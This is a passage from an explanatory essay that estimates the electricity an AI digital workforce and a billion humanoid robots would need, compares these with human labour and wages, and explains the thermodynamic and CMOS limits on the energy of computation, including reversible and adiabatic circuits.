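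Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300 chips at NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip. With the most capable models, however, each chip could run only one to five agents. Assuming a chip draws 2 kW including cooling, an eight-hour session would then use 3 to 16 kWh per agent.

| Basis of the estimate | Energy per workday | Power for 3.7 billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| One DeepSeek V4 Pro session on GB300 (NVIDIA) | 0.13 kWh | 0.014 TW |
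| 12 million tokens at 65 Wh per million | 0.8 kWh | 0.08 TW |
| OpenAI's digital workers in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.1–2.9 kWh | 0.12–0.30 TW |
| Operations at peak speed (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 3.2 kWh | 0.34 TW |
| Most capable models on chips made through 2027 (Li and Bye) | 3–16 kWh | 0.3–1.7 TW |
| Token model, corrected version | 20 kWh | 2.1 TW |

The rows for agent sessions assume that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does, which Li and Bye don't claim. Agents can work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

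In the half-cognitive case, where AI does half of the world's cognitive work, the fleet would need at most half the power shown in the last column.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their central values. The limits for the token model are the author's own. The limits for the operations method are Carlsmith's plausible range and the two rates of chip use discussed above.

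| Input | Range | Power for 3.7 billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Token model (central result 2.1 TW)** | | |
| Tokens per workday | 0.5 to 70 million | 0.09 to 12 TW |
| Price per million tokens | $0.05 to $9 | 0.08 to 14 TW |
| Delivery cost as a share of revenue | 20% to 120% | 0.7 to 4.3 TW |
| Electricity as a share of delivery cost | 5% to 20% | 0.9 to 3.5 TW |
| Electricity price per kWh | $0.08 to $0.04 | 1.6 to 3.2 TW |
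| **Operations method (central result 0.34 TW)** | | |
| FLOP/s to match a brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.003 to 34 TW |
| Share of peak speed, with overheads | 30% to 10% | 0.95 to 2.8 TW |

The delivery share can exceed 100% because some companies may sell AI below cost. The model holds electricity spending constant, so a lower electricity price means more energy and a higher result.

The uncertainties in token use and token price partly cancel out, because a more capable model costs more per token but often needs fewer tokens for the same task. SemiAnalysis gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but offsets much of that by using fewer. It is therefore better to measure the cost of a finished task, or better still its energy use. In the token model, each dollar spent on tokens corresponds to 1.2 kWh, so SemiAnalysis's $7 to $30 gives 8 to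 36 kWh per workday, a much narrower range than token use or token price gives alone.

### Electricity and wages

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a wage of $30 an hour, or $240 for an eight-hour day. The token model's estimate of 20 kWh per workday would cost $1.21, or 0.5% of that wage, and the operations method's 3.2 kWh would cost 19 cents. Even at the higher estimate, electricity would have to cost $12 per kWh, 200 times the assumed price, for the power bill alone to match the wage.

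Electricity is a small part of the price of AI, so the full token bill is a better comparison with wages. The bill is $16.80, or 7% of the $240 wage. Epoch AI found a similar gap for an hour of debugging, which might cost $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But $16.80 is more than the wage of someone who earns $10 a day, so at these prices AI would replace highly paid workers first. That may soon change. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and another year at that rate would cut the bill to $1.30.

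### Does AI work come in worker-sized pieces?

All of these estimates treat AI as a number of workers, which can be counted in several ways. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is a million workers if we count copies, 50 million if we adjust for speed, and 210 million if we also adjust for the AI working nights and weekends. The total power is the same in each case, but the power per worker is 210 times higher by the first count than by the last.

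Useful work also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of workers. A thousand copies of an AI can't finish a project a thousand times sooner if each step depends on the one before. Phil Trammell similarly argues at Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Adding copies also doesn't help with tasks the AI can't do.

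So far, AI has taken over individual tasks more than whole jobs. In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. Eight one-hour tasks may need far fewer tokens than one eight-hour task, because an agent has to keep track of what it has already done. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereads the whole record every time. After $n$ steps it has read about $1{,}000 \times n^2/2$ tokens, which is 5 million after 100 steps and 320 million after 800. Energy use should rise less steeply than the token count, because rereading stored text takes little energy and agents can shorten their records by summarising them.

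Limited evidence suggests that long tasks take many tokens. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, seemed to need an allowance of tens of millions of tokens to manage tasks that take people a few hours. The model may have used less than its allowance, but METR counts a system as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that success rate, failures double the tokens per accepted result, and someone has to check the work. SemiAnalysis's analyst tasks may also be unusually easy to automate. Management, or research where nobody knows the right approach in advance, could take several times as many tokens per workday.

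SemiAnalysis's total token use is hard to reconcile with its own examples. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or nearly 240 million per working day. If 12 million tokens did a day's work, each employee would have about 20 full-time AI workers. Many of the tokens probably go on failed attempts and on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. SemiAnalysis says some of its AI tasks would have been impossible before. It is less likely, but possible, that the firm really gets the work of 20 extra people done for each employee.

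The number of human workers therefore does not limit how much energy AI uses. If all 3.7 billion workers kept their jobs and used tokens at SemiAnalysis's rate, the AI would need 1.6 TW at 65 Wh per million tokens, or 43 TW at the token model's 1.7 kWh per million.

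## How much energy would robots use compared with human workers?

Robots that do manual work need energy for a body as well as for computing. A humanoid robot draws roughly 100 to 500 W from its battery. A person's body uses about as much, from 100 W at rest to 400 W in hard labour. A billion robots that each drew 1,000 W around the clock would need 1 TW, or 5% of the energy the world uses now, and they could work more total hours than the entire human workforce.

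### Where a humanoid's power goes

A humanoid uses a lot of power just to stand still. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) measured 135 W at the battery of a standing G1, a 33 kg robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Holding a bent knee in place takes no mechanical work, but the motor needs current to produce the turning force, and the current heats its copper windings. Computers, sensors and motor electronics use the rest. The 31 kg research robot in *X2-N* (2026) drew 74 W standing and 128 to 173 W walking. Larger robots need more power. The four-legged robot in *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) used 175 W on standby, and walking back and forth added about 400 W.

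Lifting takes little energy. Raising a 20 kg box by a metre takes 196 joules, so a robot that does it in two seconds delivers 98 W of mechanical power. The robot can lose more energy than it delivers as work. When Deniz and colleagues moved one of the G1's arms through the air, the robot used up to 27 W on top of the power it needed to stand. On average, 10% of the extra power went into mechanical work, 42% heated the motor windings, and 38% was lost to friction that rises with speed. The share of useful work would probably be higher if the hand were holding a box.

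Electric motors are inefficient at driving robot legs. *Spring-Brake! Handed Shearing Auxetics Improve Efficiency of Hopping and Standing* (2025) explains that leg motors work at low speed and high force, where they waste the most energy as heat, and that they recover little of the energy released each time the body comes down.

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's energy goes to computing. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 identified motors as the main energy user and 11 identified computing. But *CREATE* (2026) cites several robot designs in which computing uses at least as much energy as the mechanical parts. The findings differ partly because the papers cover different robots, and a factory arm that repeats one movement needs little computing.

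Slower chips can make a robot much less reliable while saving little power. *Offload or Overload* (2026) tested an AI model that turns camera images into arm movements, on a task that involved passing a roll of tape from one robot arm to another. With a newer onboard computer, which took 144 milliseconds to plan each batch of movements, the robot succeeded 80% of the time. With an older one, which took 440 milliseconds and drew only slightly less power, the arms moved jerkily and the robot succeeded 30% of the time. A more demanding model, which predicts video of what will happen next, needed two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors to respond in under a second. At the 2 kW per chip assumed earlier for the similar GB300, the two would draw about 4 kW, many times what the robot's body uses. Sharing the processors among many robots would reduce the power needed per robot, if the network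 were fast enough.

Charging losses also increase a robot's electricity use. If they add 15%, a robot that draws 460 W from its battery needs about 530 W from the wall.

| Robot | Battery | Runtime | Average power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 W | Maker's claim, power implied |
| Tesla Optimus (2022) | 2.3 kWh | 4.6 hours walking, implied | 100 W sitting, 500 W walking briskly | Maker's claim |
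| 1X NEO | 0.84 kWh | 4 hours | 210 W | Third-party list, power implied |
| Unitree G1 | – | – | 135 W standing | Measured |
| X2-N | – | – | 74 W standing, 128–173 W walking | Measured |
| Honda ASIMO | – | – | 600–900 W, about 1,000 W on stairs | Reported in 2018 |

The first row comes from Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the Optimus figures from the news site Teslarati, and NEO's from Humanoid Hub. The ASIMO figures, from *Stair Climbing Stabilization of the HRP-4 Humanoid Robot using Whole-body Admittance Control* (2018), describe a much older design. Claimed runtimes are weak evidence because makers rarely say what the robot was doing, and a robot that spends half its shift standing would last longer than one that carries boxes throughout. Figure does say that its five hours are "at peak performance".

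### Cost of transport

Engineers compare the efficiency of moving machines and animals by their cost of transport, the energy needed to move one unit of weight over one unit of distance:

$$CoT = \frac{E}{m g d} = \frac{P}{m g v}$$

Here $E$ is the energy used, $m$ the mass, $g$ the strength of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and $d$ the distance. The second form uses power $P$ and speed $v$. The result has no units, and a lower value means more efficient movement.

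*Running for Exercise Mitigates Age-Related Deterioration of Walking Economy* measured the energy older adults used walking on a treadmill. At 1.25 metres per second, its fitted curves give 4.0 W per kilogram for regular runners and 4.3 W per kilogram for regular walkers, a cost of transport of 0.32 to 0.35. The oxygen use that *Mobility related physical and functional losses due to aging and disease* gives for younger adults at a similar speed also works out to about 0.32. These gross figures include the energy the body would use at rest. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* reports that most studies find people prefer to walk at about the speed where the gross cost is lowest.

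Published robot figures often count only the mechanical work at the joints. On that basis, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) found a cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance) of 0.41 to 0.58 for a simulated Unitree G1 at one to two metres per second, which is close to a human's. With ordinary training, the result at one metre per second was 0.45, equivalent to 147 W of joint work. Adding the 135 W that the real robot uses standing still raises the figure to nearly 0.9, before most of the motor losses are counted. Better training reduced the joint work by 7–15%, which would save a smaller share of the robot's total electricity.

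| Mover | Cost of transport | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car, 1,800 kg, 18 kWh per 100 km | 0.04 | Electricity, worked example |
| Person walking | 0.32–0.35 | Food energy, measured |
| X2-N on wheels | 0.32–0.91 | Battery electricity, measured |
| Unitree G1 | 0.41–0.58 | Joint work only, simulated |
| Figure 03 at 1.2 m/s | 0.64 | Maker's claims, implied |
| Unitree H1 and Cassie, two-legged robots | 0.7–0.8 | Joint work only, simulated |
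| X2-N on legs | 1.0–1.7 | Battery electricity, measured |

The H1 and Cassie figures come from *Structural Optimization of Lightweight Bipedal Robot via SERL* (2024). The Figure 03 value uses the 61 kg weight and walking speed given by the investment research firm Sacra, and assumes the robot walks for the whole five hours.

X2-N can switch between feet and wheels, so walking and rolling can be compared on the same robot. At a commanded speed of one metre per second, it used 8,142 joules to walk 16 metres and 1,590 joules to roll the same distance with straight knees. The walking figure is high partly because the controller did not reach the commanded speed. At 173 W, 8,142 joules last 47 seconds, so the robot walked at about a third of that speed. At the full commanded speed and the same power, its cost of transport would have been just under 0.6. In *WaveForward* (2026), a four-legged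 robot used 91 Wh to complete a route on foot and 41 Wh with casters on its feet.

Wheels also save energy when a robot isn't moving. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) lists an idle power of 80 W for a four-legged robot and 0.3 W for a wheeled one, though the four-legged robot carries more hardware.

### One job, three ways

A fit labourer can sustain about 75 W of mechanical output through an eight-hour day. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the food energy it uses into work, so 75 W of output takes 300 W on top of the body's resting 100 W. Electric motors running at their best speed convert energy much more efficiently than muscle, but people need less mechanical energy to move. In simulations of four movements, *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) found that robots needed 3.3 times as much mechanical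 energy as people per kilogram of body mass. The simulations ignored contact with the ground, so they are only a rough guide to real work.

Suppose someone has to lift 1,600 boxes of 10 kg by a metre and carry each one five metres in an eight-hour shift. That allows 18 seconds per box, including the walk back. The lifting itself takes 98 joules per box, or 0.044 kWh for the whole shift, which is less than a kettle uses in two minutes.

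A person's body would use about 2 kWh. Walking 16 km at one metre per second takes around 260 W for a 70 kg worker carrying a box half the time. Bending and lifting take around 230 W, since the worker also raises their own upper body. Including the energy used to produce the food would bring the 2 kWh to 10 kWh, at the illustrative five-to-one ratio used earlier.

A humanoid that worked at the same speed and ran at 460 W would use 3.7 kWh and draw 4.2 kWh from the wall. At half the speed, it would need two shifts and draw 8.5 kWh. Humanoids have done this kind of job commercially, but not on a large scale. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Comparison Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, had moved over 100,000 plastic crates at warehouses run by the logistics firm GXO. One person moving 1,600 a day would do that in about three months.

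A sloped conveyor belt uses less energy than the humanoid because it doesn't have to move a body along with each box. If friction equals 5% of the box's weight, moving each box takes 123 joules, or about 250 joules of electricity if the motor and rollers waste half. Moving the whole shift's boxes takes 0.11 kWh, a fortieth of what the humanoid uses. At one box per second, the belt would draw 250 W and move 18 times as many boxes as the worker. But a belt running nearly empty would lose much of this advantage, and a person or machine still has to load it.

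*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar point about deliveries, where a self-driving van makes more sense than a humanoid driving a van. Humanoids are useful where the work changes from hour to hour or the building suits people, and where a specialised machine would stand idle most of the time. But every real deployment New Market Pitch examined was highly specialised.

### A billion robots

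*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes about 1 kW per robot. This is twice what Figure claims for its battery, which leaves room for charging losses, heavier work and more computing. For a fleet of $N$ robots, the average power is

$$P_R = N\,u\,p\,\left[(1 - s) + s\,r\right]$$

where $u$ is the fraction of the year each robot works and $p$ is its power. Purpose-built machines do a share $s$ of the work and use $r$ times as much energy as a humanoid for the same job. The table takes a billion humanoids, or purpose-built machines that do the same work, and sets $r$ at a cautious 0.1.

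| Assumptions for a billion robots | Average power |
|---|---|
| 1 kW, all hours of the year | 1.0 TW |
| 1 kW, 7,100 hours a year | 0.81 TW |
| 1 kW, 2,000 hours a year | 0.23 TW |
| 460 W, all hours | 0.46 TW |
| 1 kW, all hours, purpose-built machines do half the work | 0.55 TW |
| 1 kW, all hours, purpose-built machines do 90% of the work | 0.19 TW |
| 5 kW, all hours (4 kW of it for computing) | 5.0 TW |

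The 7,100 hours allow for charging. Figure's battery charges at 2 kW, so the robot needs at least 1.15 hours on the charger for every five hours of work. Swapping batteries would avoid this break.

Running a robot for fewer hours saves energy only because it does less work. The world's 3.7 billion workers put in about 7.4 trillion hours a year if each works 2,000. If robots worked as fast as people, 840 million running constantly could do all of this work, as could 3.7 billion working human hours. Both fleets would use an average of 0.84 TW at 1 kW per working robot, excluding standby power, but the larger one would need more than four times as much material to build. Replacing only manual workers would take fewer robots, because much of the world's work is mental.

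The 5 kW row shows that computing could use more energy than motors, though the AI workforce's total may already include some of that computing.

Today's fleet of humanoid robots is tiny. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Unitree's share prospectus says Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 robots in a year. Figure designed its first production line to build up to 12,000 a year. At full capacity, a thousand such lines would take about 83 years to build a billion robots.

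### The energy to build a robot

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares a humanoid's parts to a car's: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. Nobody has published a full energy account for a mass-produced humanoid, so this estimate is rough. Suppose a 61 kg robot contains 20 kg of steel, 18 kg of aluminium, 5 kg of copper, 6 kg of plastic, a 10 kg battery and 2 kg of electronics. Producing these would take about 11 gigajoules, assuming typical energy needs for each material and 1 gigajoule per kilowatt-hour of battery. The electronics account for 4 gigajoules, the aluminium for 3.6 and the battery for 2.3. Shaping and assembling the parts might bring the total to 15 gigajoules. The parts list is a guess, and recycled aluminium would take far less energy than new metal.

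Estimating the energy needed to make a robot from its price gives a higher figure than adding up its materials. The world uses roughly 5 megajoules of primary energy per dollar of output, so a robot priced at $30,000, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, would take 150 gigajoules. This is probably too high because the global average includes the energy households use for heating and driving. But adding up materials leaves out the energy used by the factories, transport and services needed to produce each part.

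Dividing the embodied energy by the robot's life turns it into an average power:

| Life of the robot | If it takes 15 gigajoules to build | If it takes 150 gigajoules to build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 480 W | 4,800 W |
| 5 years | 95 W | 950 W |
| 10 years | 48 W | 480 W |

If each robot lasts five years, keeping a billion of them in service would take between 0.1 and 0.95 TW of primary energy, on top of the electricity to run them.

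A five-year lifespan may be optimistic for a robot that runs around the clock. A car that covers 250,000 km at an average of 50 km/h has run for 5,000 hours, which the robot would reach in seven months. The robot's battery would need nearly four charges a day, so if it lasted 2,000 charges, it would need replacing after 17 months. Research prototypes wear out much faster. One of them, X2-N, had screws come loose and joints overheat after it repeatedly switched between feet and wheels. Mass-produced robots should last longer, and repairing a robot uses less energy than replacing it.

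### Electricity and the hourly wage

At 6 cents per kWh, a robot that draws 1 kW costs 6 cents an hour to run. This is 0.2% of the $30 hourly wage that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses, and about 5% of the hourly wage of someone who earns $10 for an eight-hour day.

The machine itself costs more than its electricity. A $30,000 robot costs 68 cents an hour if it works constantly for five years, or $6 an hour if it wears out after 5,000 hours. Doubling the electricity price would add 6 cents an hour in either case. Owners would have a much stronger reason to make robots durable and keep them busy than to reduce their power use, except where a smaller battery or longer runtime also saved money.

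### Machines already do the heavy work

Replacing human muscle adds little to world energy use because muscle supplies so little of the world's mechanical work. If all 3.7 billion workers sustained 75 W for 2,000 hours a year, far more than most jobs require, their output would average 0.06 TW. Engines and motors would produce more than 30 times as much if they converted only a tenth of the world's 20 TW of energy use into mechanical work.

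An excavator with a 100 kW engine can deliver as much mechanical power as 1,300 labourers. Automating it means replacing the driver with a computer, and even one that drew 500 W would use power equal to only 0.5% of the engine's output.

Robots would increase energy use much more by running machines for longer than by only replacing their operators. A 10 kW machine tool that runs for one shift, 2,000 hours a year, uses 20,000 kWh. A 1 kW humanoid in place of its operator adds 2,000 kWh. If the humanoid also keeps the tool running through nights and weekends, the tool uses 87,600 kWh a year and makes over four times as many parts. Those extra parts also require more metal, transport and power stations. Worldwide, robots that covered every hour people work now would add 0.84 TW. If they also doubled production and energy use rose in proportion, the extra production would add another 20 TW.

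## How low can the energy of a computation go?

The power an AI workforce needs depends on how much energy its chips use per operation. The server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* draws 12 kW and delivers 30 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 8-bit numbers. Chips of the present kind could probably do the same arithmetic with a few hundred times less energy. Going much lower would require computers that hardly ever erase information, and the best-known prototype saves less than half the energy an ordinary circuit uses.

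### The cost of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells with a hill between them. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. A reset puts the particle in a chosen well, wherever it started.

A system that could be in any of $W$ equally likely states has entropy $S = k \ln W$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the reset the particle could be in either well, so the entropy is $k \ln 2$. Afterwards only one well is possible, and $k \ln 1$ is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the $k \ln 2$ that the memory lost. Heat $Q$ flowing into surroundings at temperature $T$ raises their entropy by $Q/T$, which gives the Landauer limit:

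$$Q \geq kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ J at 300 K}$$

A colder computer has a lower limit, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the gain. At 30 K, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is a tenth of that at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 300 K.

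Someone who knows where the particle is can push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. A computer's circuits, however, apply the same force whatever the data, and Landauer showed that without friction no single force can bring the particle to the same end from both starting positions. If one could, the motion run backwards would lead from one starting point to two different ends, which would violate the laws of mechanics.

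Some philosophers of physics have disputed Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton described a device with one routine for a 0 and another for a 1, each of which runs without dissipating energy. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replied that both routines must return to the same next instruction, so two different histories lead to one state and the device has erased a bit. Earman and Norton also objected that the principle adds nothing to the second law. Bennett largely agreed but thought the principle was still useful for explaining what computers can and can't do.

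### Testing the limit

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a full account of the first experimental test. They held a glass bead two micrometres across in water with a laser that jumped between two positions 10,000 times a second, which created two energy wells about a micrometre apart. To erase the bit stored in the bead's position, they dimmed the laser so that the energy barrier between the wells fell from more than 8 $kT$ to about 2.2 $kT$. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards one well, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's recorded path to calculate the heat, and averaged a few hundred repetitions for each setting.

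Fast erasures released more heat than the limit. As the erasures became slower, the average heat fell and levelled off at $kT \ln 2$. The team measured only the heat from the drag and used simulations to estimate the rest at about a tenth of the limit. The whole procedure succeeded at most about 95% of the time, because the bead could hop back while the hill was rising. An unreliable reset leaves some uncertainty in the memory, which lowers the limit to 71% of $kT \ln 2$ at 95% success.

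Later experiments used very different memories. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) describes using magnetic fields to reset tiny magnets, and *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports heat compatible with the limit. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a test that replaced the laser wells with a camera and electrodes. A computer tracked a particle and applied the force that an imaginary pair of wells would exert, which let the researchers choose almost any shape of well. More recent tests listed in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) used a single atom, superconducting circuits and a levitated particle.

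### How far away are today's chips?

The server uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 140 million times the physical minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an ordinary circuit erases many bits during one operation.

Even the simplest parts of a circuit lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two random inputs carry two bits of information. The output is 0 three times out of four and carries only 0.81 bits, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Landauer's own example loses the same amount, but he prints it as 1.18 $k$ instead of 0.82 $k$, apparently because he forgot to convert from bits.)

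A multiplier contains many such gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch at a time, each operation takes 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation would take between 120 and 12,000 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy per operation is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the server uses between 12,000 and 1.2 million times as much.

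The need for reliability narrows the gap further, because random thermal motion would constantly flip a transistor that worked at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that dependable storage needs 10 to 100 times more energy than that limit, which leaves a gap of a factor of 100 to 100,000.

The number of erasures depends on the circuit as well as the arithmetic. Multiplying two random numbers loses only a few bits if the whole product is kept, since the product contains most of the information in the inputs. An ordinary multiplier loses far more because it throws away its intermediate results.

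### Why ordinary chips stop above the limit

Nearly all of today's chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. In a CMOS circuit a 1 is a charged wire and a 0 is an uncharged one, and every change from 1 to 0 dumps the stored charge as heat. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that such a chip could use per operation by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

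$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

$Q_S$ is the heat per transistor switch and $N_T$ is the number of switches. $C_L$ is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), $L$ is the average wire length, $N$ is the number of wires charged, and $V$ is the voltage.

Much of the energy goes into charging the wires. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007, because it barely changes as wires get thinner. NVIDIA's H100 chip has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit, not counting the transistor itself.

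Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But circuits run more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation, and in studies of real circuits the energy per operation was lowest at around 0.2 volts. Ho and colleagues allow for a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

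Leakage could have been a far worse obstacle. If a chip had 80 billion transistors of an older flat design, each leaking 10 billionths of an amp, it would lose 520 W while idle. The fin-shaped transistors that replaced them in the 2010s can leak so little that 80 billion of them would lose about 0.01 W.

Combining these ranges, Ho and colleagues reach a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. This is about 207 times better than the H100 after adjusting for precision, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. For 8-bit numbers, the corresponding limit is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, 470 times less than the server uses. Based on the power and speed given for a whole data centre, NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips could become 170 to 330 times more efficient before reaching the limit, depending on the precision.

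The range that Ho and colleagues published for wires matches a formula with $V$ in place of $V^2$, which may be an error. If their simulation also used $V$, the corrected limit would be roughly twice as efficient, a change well within the stated uncertainty.

A more serious gap is memory. The estimate covers wires inside the arithmetic unit, but AI chips spend much of their energy fetching data from elsewhere. These are the typical costs that Ho and colleagues list for present hardware:

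| Step | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ J | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² J | 1.7 billion |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. If the server handles requests in batches of 100 and does two operations per weight for each request, reading 8-bit weights adds 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules to each operation. That is half the energy the server now uses per operation and over 200 times the CMOS limit for arithmetic. Chips can't get close to that limit unless memory also improves or is placed much closer to the arithmetic circuits.

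### Computing without erasing

Discarding information is the only part of a computation that has to release heat. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalls that many physicists in the 1950s wrongly assumed every step had to release about $kT$. A reversible computer avoids this heat by using steps whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs.

In 1961 Landauer described a suitable gate, now known as the Toffoli gate. It takes three bits, $p$, $q$ and $r$, leaves $p$ and $q$ unchanged, and flips $r$ if $p$ and $q$ are both 1.

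| Input $p\,q\,r$ | Output $p\,q\,r$ |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Each output comes from exactly one input, so no information disappears. If $r$ starts at 0, it ends as $p$ AND $q$. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

Landauer doubted that a useful computer could work this way. Each AND gate needs a fresh 0 to write on, so the machine fills up with intermediate results. Clearing them at the end would release the heat that the gates had not released.

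In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the calculation while keeping its intermediate results, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. The backward run returns the memory that held the intermediate results to 0 without erasing anything.

For example, a circuit can find whether $p$, $q$ and $s$ are all 1 by using two extra bits, $a$ and $b$, that start at 0. One Toffoli gate sets $a$ to $p$ AND $q$. A second sets $b$ to $a$ AND $s$, which is the answer. Repeating the first gate returns $a$ to 0. This takes three gates instead of two, and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

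Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps. Its larger drawback is memory use, because a calculation with a million steps needs a million records of what it did. Breaking the work into segments reduces the memory needed. If the calculation itself uses 100 units of memory, it can run in 100 segments of 10,000 steps, saving a 100-unit copy of its state at the end of each segment and then clearing that segment's record. Peak memory use is then about 20,000 units instead of a million. To clear the saved copies as well, the computer must run the whole calculation forwards twice and backwards twice, which takes four times as many steps as an ordinary computer would need.

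### Charging slowly

Reversible logic saves little on its own, because CMOS circuits lose thousands of times more energy charging wires than the Landauer limit requires. Connecting a wire of capacitance $C$ to a fixed voltage $V$ loses $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ as heat, whatever the wire's resistance, and discharging it loses the same amount.

Adiabatic circuits reduce this loss by raising the voltage gradually. If charging takes a time $t$, the current is $CV/t$. A current $I$ through a resistance $R$ produces heat at a rate of $I^2R$, so the loss is

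$$E_{loss} = \left(\frac{CV}{t}\right)^2 R\,t = \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

which holds when $t$ is much longer than $RC$, the natural charging time of the wire. Taking twice as long halves the loss. At $t = 20RC$ it is a tenth of the ordinary loss. When the voltage falls again, most of the charge flows back to the power supply, which can use it in the next cycle.

The two ideas depend on each other. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, explains that charge can return to the supply only if the circuit undoes the computation that put it there. Otherwise the circuit has to dump the charge and loses the full $CV^2$.

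### Slower chips, and more of them

A chip that runs at half speed loses half as much energy per operation. It also does half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two of these chips do the work of one full-speed chip and use half the power. Doing the same work at $1/n$ of full speed takes $n$ times as many chips and, in the ideal case, $1/n$ of the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this suits AI, which already runs on many processors in parallel.

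Leakage limits how far this can go. A slow chip spends longer on each operation and leaks the whole time. If leakage at full speed is a fraction $\lambda$ of the switching loss, energy per operation changes in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{n} + \lambda n$$

which is lowest at $n = 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Suppose an adiabatic chip starts with the same losses as an ordinary one. If leakage is 2% of the total, the upper figure that Ho and colleagues cite from a 2014 study, the best choice is to run at a seventh of full speed, which saves a factor of 3.5 with seven times as many chips. If an H100 leaked only 0.01 W out of 700 W, the saving could reach a factor of 130, but with 260 times as many chips.

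At present prices, even halving the speed of chips to save energy would lose money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Replacing one H100 with two running at half speed would cost another $30,000 and save $1,500 in electricity. For the buyer to break even, electricity would have to cost 20 times as much, or $2 per kWh. The trade-off would be different in an economy where robots made chips cheaply and power was scarce.

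### The prototypes

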